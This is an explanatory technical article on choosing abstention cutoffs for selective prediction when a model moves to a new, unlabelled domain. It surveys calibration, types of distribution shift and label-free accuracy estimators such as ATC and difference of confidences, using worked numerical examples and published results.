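# Setting an abstention cutoff on a new domain without labels

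## Abstention cutoffs and what changes on a new domain

A machine-learning model that answers questions gets some of them wrong, and in many uses a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, lets the model abstain. The model scores each answer, and the system returns only those that score high enough. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on automatic character recognition, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers, medical diagnosis and large language models (LLMs).

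Whoever deploys such a system has to decide how high is high enough. With a set of questions and their correct answers in hand, that is mostly a matter of counting. It gets much harder when the system moves to questions of another kind and nobody has yet worked out the correct answers to them. The *source domain* is the data for which correct answers are available and on which developers tuned or checked the model. The *new domain* is the data the model now faces, with inputs but no correct answers. (Papers usually call it the target domain.)

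### Coverage and selective risk

A model gives the answer $f(x)$ to a question $x$, whose correct answer is $y$. The model also gives each answer a *confidence score* $\kappa(x)$, and a higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be correct. For a classifier, the score is usually the softmax probability of the top answer, where softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. For an LLM, the score can come from the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's stated confidence, or how closely several sampled answers agree in meaning. The system abstains when the score is below the *cutoff* $\theta$.

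Two quantities describe what a cutoff does, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers:

$$\phi(\theta) = \Pr[\kappa(x) \ge \theta]$$

*Selective risk* is the error rate among the answered inputs only:

$$R(\theta) = \Pr[f(x) \ne y \mid \kappa(x) \ge \theta] = \frac{\Pr[f(x) \ne y \text{ and } \kappa(x) \ge \theta]}{\phi(\theta)}$$

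The user sets an *error budget* $\alpha$, the highest selective risk they will accept. The aim is to maximize coverage while keeping $R(\theta) \le \alpha$.

In this invented example, a model has answered 1,000 source questions and someone has graded every answer. The last two columns show coverage and selective risk when the cutoff is set at the bottom of each confidence band.

| Confidence score | Questions | Errors | Error rate in band | Coverage | Selective risk |
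|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and up | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.8s | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 70% | 3.7% |
| 0.7s | 120 | 18 | 15.0% | 82% | 5.4% |
| 0.6s | 100 | 26 | 26.0% | 92% | 7.6% |
| below 0.6 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 100% | 10.0% |

Suppose at most 5% of answers may be wrong. A cutoff of 0.8 lets through 26 errors in 700 answers, or 3.7%. A cutoff of 0.7 lets through 44 in 820, or 5.4%, which is too many. So the cutoff goes at 0.8, and the system answers 70% of the questions.

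The answers in the 0.8s are wrong 8% of the time, well above the error budget. The system can still give them and stay within the budget because 500 much safer answers lower the overall error rate. The right cutoff therefore depends on both the accuracy of each band and the number of questions in it, and either can change on a new domain.

### Choosing the cutoff when labels exist

A cutoff can meet the budget on a finite sample by luck, and a search over many cutoffs tends to pick the lucky ones, so the standard procedures compare the budget with an upper confidence bound on the selective risk instead of the raw error count. For $k$ errors among $n$ answered questions, the usual (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would turn up with probability only $\delta$:

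$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j} = \delta$$

For 26 errors in 700, the bound is about 4.8% at 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.1$) and about 5.1% at 95%. A user who requires 95% confidence must raise the cutoff to 0.9, where the bound is about 3.4%, which reduces coverage by 20 points.

Procedures differ in how they search for a cutoff. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the strictest cutoff, loosen it step by step and stop before the bound first exceeds $\alpha$. They search this way because selective risk does not always rise as the cutoff falls, since a lower band of scores can be more accurate than the one above it. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a grid of $K$ candidate cutoffs in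 advance for LLM question answering. They compute each bound at the stricter level $\delta/K$ and take the most permissive cutoff that passes. If none passes, the procedure reports that the risk budget cannot be met with that model and score.

This works well with labels from the right domain. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They asked for a selective risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, and the resulting cutoff gave 0.92% error at 78.6% coverage on held-out test images.

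The guarantee requires future questions to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) still proves its guarantees under that condition. More labels from the source domain tighten the bound but do not make the condition true.

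### Calibration

So far the confidence score has only had to rank answers. Squaring every score, for instance, would move the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.64 and leave the same 700 questions answered. *Calibration* asks for more, namely that stated confidence match the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

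$$\Pr[f(x) = y \mid \kappa(x) = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

so that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 are correct. To measure the departure from this ideal they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error. The model in the example is underconfident by this standard, since its answers in the 0.8s are right 92% of the time.

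The most common correction for miscalibration is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw outputs $z$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax, so the new confidence is $\max_k \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 does the reverse. The top answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Developers fit $T$ on held-out labelled data. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

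Temperature scaling does little for abstention itself. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that it improved calibration across several image networks but barely changed which answers ranked highest, so the trade-off between coverage and selective risk stayed about the same. When labels are available, calibration matters little, because the labels can be used to set the cutoff whatever the scores mean. Calibration becomes central without labels, because a score that stayed calibrated on the new domain would give the error rate above any cutoff. But Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit $T$ and the later data share a distribution, which is the same condition as before.

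### Four ways a domain can change

Let $p$ be the source distribution and $q$ the new one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists covariate, label and concept shift as the main kinds of distribution shift. New subpopulations deserve separate treatment here because a remedy that works for milder covariate shifts fails on them.

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of right answers for any given input does not: $q(x) \ne p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. For example, developers test a general-knowledge assistant mostly on geography, with some chemistry, and then a school adopts it and half the questions are about chemistry. If the model is also unchanged, its chance of being right on any particular question stays the same. The error rate at a given confidence score can still change, because it is an average over every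 question that receives that score. If chemistry answers scored 0.85 are wrong more often than geography answers scored 0.85, the error rate at 0.85 rises when chemistry makes up more of the answers with that score.

Under **label shift**, the frequencies of the right answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer are distributed as before ($q(y) \ne p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$). For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs interact, and the right answer is "yes" for half the source questions but only a tenth of those in the new domain. If the model gets 95% of the "yes" cases and 80% of the "no" cases right, its accuracy drops from 87.5% to 81.5% only because "no" has become more common. Label shift fits tasks with a short fixed list of answers, but it poorly describes open-ended question answering, where almost every question has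 its own answer.

Under **concept shift**, the right answer to the same input changes, so $q(y \mid x) \ne p(y \mid x)$. One example is "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used question-answering dataset, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. Models trained on older data lost roughly 15 points of accuracy on questions asked in the present, even when they could search an updated collection of documents. A fixed model that answers from memory receives the same input as before, so its confidence in the outdated answer is just as high.

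**New subpopulations.** The new domain contains a kind of input that the source domain lacked. For example, an assistant tested on single-fact questions starts to receive questions that chain two facts, such as which country the director of a given film was born in. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, describes the source distribution $p$ and the new distribution $q$ as mixtures of groups, $p = \sum_d w_d P_d$ and $q = \sum_d v_d P_d$. A new subpopulation is a group with $w_d = 0$ and $v_d > 0$. This kind of shift can also be a covariate shift, since the right answers need not have changed, but it is a severe one. A standard remedy for covariate shift, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, weights each source question by $q(x)/p(x)$, which helps only if the source domain contains some questions of each kind. The vocabulary is unsettled.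 *WILDS* reserves "subpopulation shift" for changed proportions of known groups, whereas *BREEDS* (2020), an image benchmark, uses the phrase for groups absent from training.

Actual moves between domains often combine several of these, and nothing in the unlabelled questions says in what proportions.

### What happened to softmax confidence on unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early study of abstention in question answering under such shifts. Kamath and colleagues trained the language model BERT on a source domain, SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. The unfamiliar questions came from five other sets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. These sets differ from SQuAD in their passages, which come from news stories and web snippets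 as well as Wikipedia, and in their questions, which include trivia and, in HotpotQA, questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one unfamiliar set.

When the model had to answer every question, it scored 81% on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the unfamiliar sets, and 18% on SearchQA. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers. Softmax confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a score of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere, so a single cutoff for the mixture let through too many errors on unfamiliar questions.

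Some of that gap comes from how answers are marked. SQuAD accepts several answers per question at test time, which makes the model look underconfident there. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident "errors" that the improved method described below made on TriviaQA, and found that 62 were acceptable alternatives or slightly different stretches of text. On HotpotQA, 34 of 100 were, so marking does not explain the whole gap.

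Their main measure was coverage at a fixed accuracy. The improved method added a small second classifier that uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities, to predict whether the model's answer is right. They trained it on SQuAD questions and labelled questions from an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
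|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second classifier, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second classifier, SQuAD and another unfamiliar set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, about two thirds of the improvement required no unfamiliar data, and even the best version's ranking was far from perfect.

When the test questions all came from SQuAD or all from an unfamiliar dataset, plain softmax confidence did about as well as the second classifier. Much of its weaker performance on the mixture therefore came from comparing scores across domains, since a score of 0.6 meant something different on SQuAD than on TriviaQA. On a wholly new domain, softmax confidence may still rank answers adequately while the old cutoff is badly wrong. Coverage at 80% accuracy is calculated using the correct answers to the test questions, so it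 measures how well the best possible cutoff would do. Finding that cutoff without the answers is a separate problem, which Kamath and colleagues did not set out to solve.

LLMs can have the same problem as BERT. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) moved four LLM cutoffs from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and all four led to more errors than their target allowed. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved cutoffs between two sets of long factual answers, and errors stayed roughly on target.

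### The same model, a new domain

Suppose the model from the example is given 1,000 questions from a new domain. It scores 350 of them at 0.9 or more, 200 in the 0.8s, 150 in the 0.7s, 150 in the 0.6s and 150 below 0.6. Nobody has marked the answers, but the counts are enough to work out the coverage of every cutoff and how many errors a 5% budget would allow.

| Cutoff | Source coverage | Source selective risk | New-domain coverage | Errors the budget allows | Actual errors |
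|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 2.0% | 35% | 17 of 350 | unknown |
| 0.8 | 70% | 3.7% | 55% | 27 of 550 | unknown |
| 0.7 | 82% | 5.4% | 70% | 35 of 700 | unknown |
| 0.6 | 92% | 7.6% | 85% | 42 of 850 | unknown |
| none | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 50 of 1,000 | unknown |

The model is less confident than it was on the source domain, which suggests the questions are harder. Keeping the old cutoff of 0.8 would reduce coverage by 15 points, and it would stay within the error budget only if those 550 answers contain no more than 27 errors. They might contain 20, or 120 if the scores no longer track accuracy, as happened with BERT. Filling in the last column requires labels or an assumption about how the domain has changed, because unlabelled inputs provably cannot determine accuracy in general. Where should the new cutoff go, given only these counts and the marked source questions?

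## Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

In the running example, half of the source questions scored 0.9 or more, compared with 35% of the new ones. This drop in confidence is some evidence about how many of the new answers are wrong, and several methods convert it into an estimate of accuracy on the new domain. That estimate would fill in the bottom row of the table, where the model answers everything, but it is not yet a cutoff.

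Models tend to be less confident where they err, so their confidence can help estimate their accuracy. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran image classifiers on many altered test sets, including 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared each classifier's average confidence on a test set with its true accuracy there. Averaged over all classifiers and collections, a straight-line fit on average confidence accounted for about 86% of the variation in accuracy, though it accounted for only 54% for one network, ConvNeXt, on corrupted ImageNet. The model already computes the confidence scores, so the user can repeat the estimate for each new batch of questions without training a second model or labeling anything from the new domain.

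### Average confidence and difference of confidences

*Average confidence* takes the mean score of the new answers as the estimated accuracy:

$$\widehat{A}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa(x_i)$$

Suppose the confidence scores in each band of the running example average to the band's midpoint, and those below 0.6 average 0.5. The mean confidence is then 0.84 on the source questions and 0.79 on the new ones, so the estimated accuracy on the new questions is 79%.

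Average confidence matches accuracy on average if the model is calibrated on the new domain. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. If answers with a score of $p$ are right with probability $p$, then accuracy is the average of those probabilities, which is the average score. Each answer also behaves like the toss of a coin with a known bias, so the number of right answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which gives error bars. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated scores that were calibrated by construction, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence tracked the decline without bias, even in batches of 100 answers.

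The estimate doesn't require full calibration, only that average confidence match accuracy, since overconfidence in some answers can offset underconfidence in others. But even the average is often off. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on the source domain frequently lose their calibration under covariate shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the dangerous case for radar, where average confidence can exceed accuracy and the estimate then understates the error rate. The model in the running example errs in the other direction, with an average confidence of 84% and an accuracy of 90% on the source domain.

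*Difference of confidences*, which Guillory and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for a gap of that kind. It starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\widehat{A}_{\text{DoC}} = A_{\text{source}} - \left(\bar{\kappa}_{\text{source}} - \bar{\kappa}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

In the example this gives 90% − (84% − 79%) = 85%. The model no longer has to be calibrated, but it must be miscalibrated by the same amount on both domains for the estimate to be exact. If the amount differs, the correction does harm when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign or shrinks by more than half from the source domain to the new one. Kivimäki and colleagues argue for a stricter condition, that the correction helps only when the original over- or underconfidence grows. However, it also helps when a model is overconfident by 6 points on the source domain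 and by 4 on the new one, because average confidence is then off by 4 points and difference of confidences by only 2.

Temperature scaling closes most of the gap on the source domain. The two estimates then nearly coincide, and both depend on the model staying calibrated on the new domain. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that existing methods for calibrating to a new domain all work from source data and rely on overestimates of accuracy on the new domain. It proposes starting from a more realistic estimate. Calibrating on a new domain is therefore largely the same problem as estimating accuracy there, and neither makes the other easy to solve.

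### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, dropped the requirement that scores be probabilities. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has two steps. On the marked source questions, find the ATC threshold $t$ such that the share of answers scoring below it equals the error rate:

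$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[s(x) < t] = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim p}[f(x) \ne y]$$

Then take the share of new questions that score below the same $t$ as the estimated error rate on the new domain:

$$\widehat{E}_{\text{ATC}} = \Pr_{x \sim q}[s(x) < t]$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the source and new distributions, as before, and $s(x)$ is a score such as $\kappa(x)$.

In the running example the source error rate is 10%, so $t$ must have 100 of the 1,000 source questions below it. Of these, 80 score below 0.6, so the other 20 must come from the 100 in the 0.6s. If those 100 are evenly spread, $t$ is 0.62. On the new domain, 150 questions score below 0.6, and a fifth of the 150 in the 0.6s, or 30, score between 0.60 and 0.62. In total, 180 questions fall below the threshold, which gives an estimated error rate of 18% and accuracy of 82%.

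The ATC threshold $t$ is used to estimate how many answers are wrong and is different from the abstention cutoff. It doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 100 source answers below 0.62, only about 35 are wrong and the other 65 are right, while 65 wrong answers score above the threshold. The total is still correct because $t$ is chosen so that, on the source domain, there are as many right answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it. ATC is exact on the new domain if these two groups are again equal in size, but nothing guarantees that they will be.

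ATC only counts the answers on either side of a threshold, so its estimate depends on the order of the scores, not their values. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, proved that two scores give the same estimate if they rank all answers alike. The common scores all do this with two classes, but can rank answers differently with three or more. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) have the same maximum, but the first has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and so ranks as more confident under negative entropy. Garg and colleagues tried both maximum confidence and negative entropy. Maaz and colleagues compared more scores on tweets and banking queries, found small differences, and recommended maximum confidence.

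### How well ATC did in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on the image networks DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, and on DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and to flag toxic comments. The new domains included corrupted photographs, newly collected images and drawings of ImageNet objects, satellite images from later years, and reviews by people not in the training data. They also used new subpopulations from *BREEDS*, which keep the same broad classes but contain new kinds of animal or object. They used labels from the new domains only to check the estimates.

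The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source domain. "Reweighting" averages the source-domain error rates across confidence bands, weighting each band by its share of the new questions. Garg and colleagues also compared ATC with a method based on disagreement between two models.

| New domain | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
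|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Living-17 (*BREEDS*), familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 11.05 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 26.96 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
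| Entity-13 (*BREEDS*), new subpopulations | 21.64 | 21.22 | 22.02 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| Nonliving-26 (*BREEDS*), new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 31.53 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

An error of 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts is remarkable for a method that consists of two counts. The 1.59-point error on Amazon reviews is less impressive than it looks, because a change of reviewers is a mild shift and simply averaging the model's confidence gave an error of only 2.38 points.

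ATC is less accurate on new subpopulations. Across the four *BREEDS* datasets, the better version's accuracy estimates were off by about 7 to 18 points, too much for a user with a 5% error budget. Living-17 suggests that the new subpopulations cause this error. Familiar and new subpopulations went through the same image corruptions, but the error rose from about 4 points to 11 or more when the animals were new.

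Negative entropy did much better than the other score on natural ImageNet shifts but much worse on corruptions, where temperature scaling nearly doubled its error from 2.61 to 4.89. A user without labels cannot tell which version will do better on the new domain, so the best figure in each row somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice.

In their original version of difference of confidences, Guillory and colleagues fitted a regression on labelled, artificially shifted data to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. Garg and colleagues tried this on Living-17, fitting the regression on familiar subpopulations and applying it to new ones. The error fell from 24.4 points without the regression to 13.3 with it, but ATC reached 10.2 with no regression. The relation between confidence and accuracy on one kind of shift did not carry over to the other, and more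 labelled examples of the wrong shift would not have fixed that.

### A case in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues analysed a small artificial problem to see why a single threshold might still work after a shift. The right answer $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input has two features, a reliable one and a shortcut. In pictures of birds, these might be the bird's shape and the background. The reliable feature always has the same sign as $y$, but its size is spread evenly over a range $[\gamma, c]$, so it is sometimes weak. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and usually matches $y$. The classifier predicts the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the two features, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

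To illustrate, suppose the reliable feature has a weight of 1 and its size is spread evenly from 1 to 11, while the shortcut has a weight of 5. When the shortcut points the right way, the answer is right and the total is at least 6 from zero. When it points the wrong way, the answer is wrong if the reliable feature is smaller than 5, as it is for 40% of those inputs. If the shortcut misleads on 20% of source inputs, the source error rate is 8%. The 8% of inputs with the lowest confidence have totals within 2 of zero, and all of them have a misleading shortcut and a reliable feature between 3 and 7.

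If the shortcut misleads on half the inputs of the new domain, the true error rate is 40% of 50%, or 20%. The share of inputs within 2 of zero is also 20%. The two figures agree for any proportion because this shift changes only how many inputs have a misleading shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved the general result and a bound for finite data. With 10,000 marked source inputs and the shortcut misleading on a fifth of them, the bound places ATC's estimate within about 5 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% probability.

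In the same example, ATC can fail if misleading shortcuts stay at 20% but the reliable feature ranges only from 1 to 6, as it might when every photograph is blurred. Answers are still wrong below 5, which is now 80% of the inputs with a misleading shortcut, so the error rate is 16%. ATC counts the inputs with a misleading shortcut between 3 and 6, which are 60% of that group, so it estimates an error rate of 12%, or 88% accuracy when the true accuracy is 84%. On the source domain, confident wrong answers (between 1 and 3) had balanced unconfident right ones (between 5 and 7). The narrower range keeps all the confident wrong answers but removes the unconfident right ones above 6. If the upper limit had fallen only to 8, for instance, both groups would have stayed whole and the estimate would have been exact.

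Real classifiers have many features, so this can't show which shifts are safe, but it suggests that ATC should do well when a new domain changes the mix of familiar kinds of input and badly when the evidence for the right answer gets weaker. The *BREEDS* results fit that pattern.

### Spread over classes, and raw outputs

ATC looks at each answer separately and can miss a failure that is obvious from all of them together. Under some shifts a classifier starts to put nearly everything into a few classes, with high confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with what they call dispersity, the spread of predictions over the classes. Their preferred measure stacks the softmax probabilities for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes into a matrix $P$ and takes its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, scaled to be at most 1:

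$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\, n}}$$

With ten classes, fully confident predictions score 1 if they are spread evenly across the classes and about 0.32 if they are all for the same class, although average confidence is 100% in both cases. Predictions that give every class equal probability score 0.1.

Across all the tests, the nuclear norm accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy, against 89% for ATC. The difference was largest where confidence did worst, as with ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet (97% against 41%). ATC was slightly ahead on a set of corruptions that imitate depth and camera movement. These figures measure how closely the points follow a straight line, which is easier than estimating accuracy correctly. Converting the nuclear norm into an accuracy requires a line fitted on labelled, artificially corrupted data. Datasets of newly collected images and sketches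 of ImageNet objects did fall near that line.

Dispersity can mislead because it treats an even spread of predictions as a good sign. When Deng and colleagues made the rarest class less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent, the combined measures became less reliable, while average confidence and difference of confidences remained reliable. In the earlier drug interaction example, "no" became the right answer nine times in ten, so a model should answer "no" most of the time. Open-ended questions also have no fixed list of classes across which predictions could be spread.

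Another complaint about ATC is that it applies one threshold to every class, although a model may be trustworthy at 0.7 on one class and not on another. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, replace the threshold with a learned map of where the model tends to be right. ALSA (anchors in logit space for accuracy estimation) works with the logits, the network's raw outputs before the softmax. It places several anchors $a_j$ among them, each with a strength $h_j$, positive or negative, and a rate of decay $v_j$. The estimated probability that an answer with logits $z$ is right is

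$$\sigma\Big(\sum_j h_j\, e^{-v_j^2\, d(z,a_j)^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 and $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Liu and colleagues fit the anchors on marked source data and average the probabilities over the new inputs. An input far from every anchor gets the probability of a random guess, a crude but sensible default for unfamiliar material.

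The stated reason for using logits is that softmax discards information, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change its output. ALSA keeps that information, but cosine distance discards the overall size of the logits, which is what temperature scaling adjusts. The two methods use different information, and the errors below, in percentage points, reflect this.

| New domain | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | ALSA |
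|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 | 0.97 |
| Office-31 (photographs from other sources) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 7.77 |
| Research papers from other years | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 1.30 |
| Fresh ImageNet photographs | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 4.18 |

ALSA is much more accurate than ATC on Office-31 and on the research papers, where ATC failed badly. ATC is still better on the kind of image shifts it became known for handling. ATC's error on Amazon reviews is also more than three times what Garg and colleagues measured on a different split of the data, so an estimator's published error is only a limited guide to its error in the next application, even on the same dataset.

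Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, deal with unequal classes more directly. They calibrate confidence separately for each class, so that a common class does not determine the correction for a rare one. They also combine several calibrated scores instead of relying on one, which addresses the difficulty of choosing between maximum confidence and entropy without labels.

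### Calibrated confidence-based monitoring

Other methods also use average confidence but try to correct the scores first. In the basic version, a user replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score on the source domain, then averages the corrected scores over the new questions. In the running example, answers in the five bands were right 98%, 92%, 85%, 74% and 62.5% of the time. Applying those rates to the new counts gives an estimate of about 141 errors, or 86% accuracy. This is the same calculation as the reweighting in the table from Garg and colleagues, where it did poorly on image networks.

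The same counts have now produced estimates of 79%, 82%, 85% and 86%. The spread is wider than the entire error budget of 5%.

The basic form ignores the problem that the geography and chemistry questions illustrated earlier. Suppose that 160 of the 200 source answers in the 0.8s are about geography, with 8 errors, and 40 are about chemistry, also with 8. Together they are wrong 8% of the time. If half the new answers in that band are about chemistry, the rate becomes 12.5%. Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis (2024), in *We Don't Need No Labels*, correct for this:

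1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from new ones, and use its output to estimate $q(x)/p(x)$, how much more common each source input is in the new domain.
2. Fit the correction from scores to accuracy again on the marked source data, counting each example in proportion to that ratio.
3. Apply the correction to the new scores and average them.

The method comes with a guarantee. If $c(x)$ is the corrected score and $A$ the true accuracy on the new domain, then

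$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_q[c(x)] - A\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\,\big|\Pr_q[f(x)=y \mid c(x)] - c(x)\big|\,\Big],$$

so the estimation error is at most the calibration error of the corrected scores on the new domain. Keeping the right-hand side small takes a covariate shift among kinds of input that the source data already contain, so the method has nothing to offer on the new subpopulations that defeated ATC.

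Białek and colleagues tested it on US census data, with tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained models on one year, fitted the correction on the next and estimated performance over the two years after that, for 603 combinations of dataset and model. It beat ATC and difference of confidences on every metric they tried. However, data from the same state a year or two later represents a mild shift. All three researchers also work for NannyML, which publishes monitoring software that includes the basic form of the method.

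A comparison by Kivimäki and colleagues helps explain why studies disagree about ATC. They trained seven classifiers, none of them neural networks, on artificial data, then raised the share of difficult inputs and estimated accuracy in batches of 500. When the true boundary between the classes was a straight line, estimates from calibrated average confidence were off by 1.3 points on average, and those from calibrated ATC by 4.9. On simulated scores that were calibrated by construction, ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew.

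In the running example, ATC reports 180 errors among the new answers, but there are about 141 if each band keeps its source error rate. ATC counts every additional question below the threshold as an additional error, although about 65% of the answers below it were right on the source domain. It therefore overestimates errors if the model stays calibrated, but if a network grows overconfident on unfamiliar data, the overestimate is roughly the correction needed. This probably explains much of ATC's success on image networks, and it means that the success depends on the networks being overconfident by about the right amount.

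Kivimäki and colleagues also used the seven classifiers to measure directly how estimation error relates to calibration error. For average confidence with calibrated scores, the two errors had a correlation of 0.98 in the straight-line task and 0.99 in a second task with a curved true boundary. For difference of confidences, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.99. For ATC they were only 0.26 and 0.61, as expected, because ATC ignores the values of the scores. The high correlations for average confidence follow partly from the bound above, but they also show that estimation error nearly reaches that bound in practice.

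In the second task, logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on the source domain, with a calibration error of 0.1%. As difficult inputs became more common, its accuracy fell from 80% to 52% and its calibration error rose to 27%, even though the correct answer for each input had not changed. Average confidence reflected almost none of this drop in accuracy. The calibration error on the new domain would have revealed the problem, but computing it requires labels from that domain.

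ATC doesn't need calibrated scores, but it still needs the relation between scores and errors to hold, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* warns of substantial bias when that relation changes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to all these estimators relying entirely on the model under test, whose predictions the shift may already have distorted. It proposes adding a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, as a second source of evidence. Another way to get outside evidence, which takes fewer resources, is to train a second model on the same source data and count how often the two models disagree.

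## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a second model answers the 1,000 new questions from the running example and disagrees with the first model on 300 of them. Together, the models have made at least 300 errors, so their average error rate is at least 15%. This bound holds however the domain has changed, and it doesn't require labels or calibrated models.

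Confidence scores don't reveal when a model is confidently wrong about chemistry, but a second model that learned chemistry differently will often contradict it. This is the best argument for using agreement, which also requires no labels. On the other 700 questions, however, the two models gave the same answer and may both be wrong. Disagreement sets a minimum for the number of errors but no useful maximum, so estimating accuracy from it requires an assumption about the errors the models share.

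### Error rates from several independent classifiers

The oldest assumption is that classifiers err independently. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, credit Dawid and Skene with putting the problem into a graphical model in 1979, and note that medical researchers face the same problem when they assess diagnostic tests without a gold standard. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), the assumption takes this form for any two classifiers $f_i$ and $f_j$ that answer +1 or −1:

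$$\Pr[f_i(x) = a,\ f_j(x) = a' \mid y] = \Pr[f_i(x) = a \mid y]\ \Pr[f_j(x) = a' \mid y]$$

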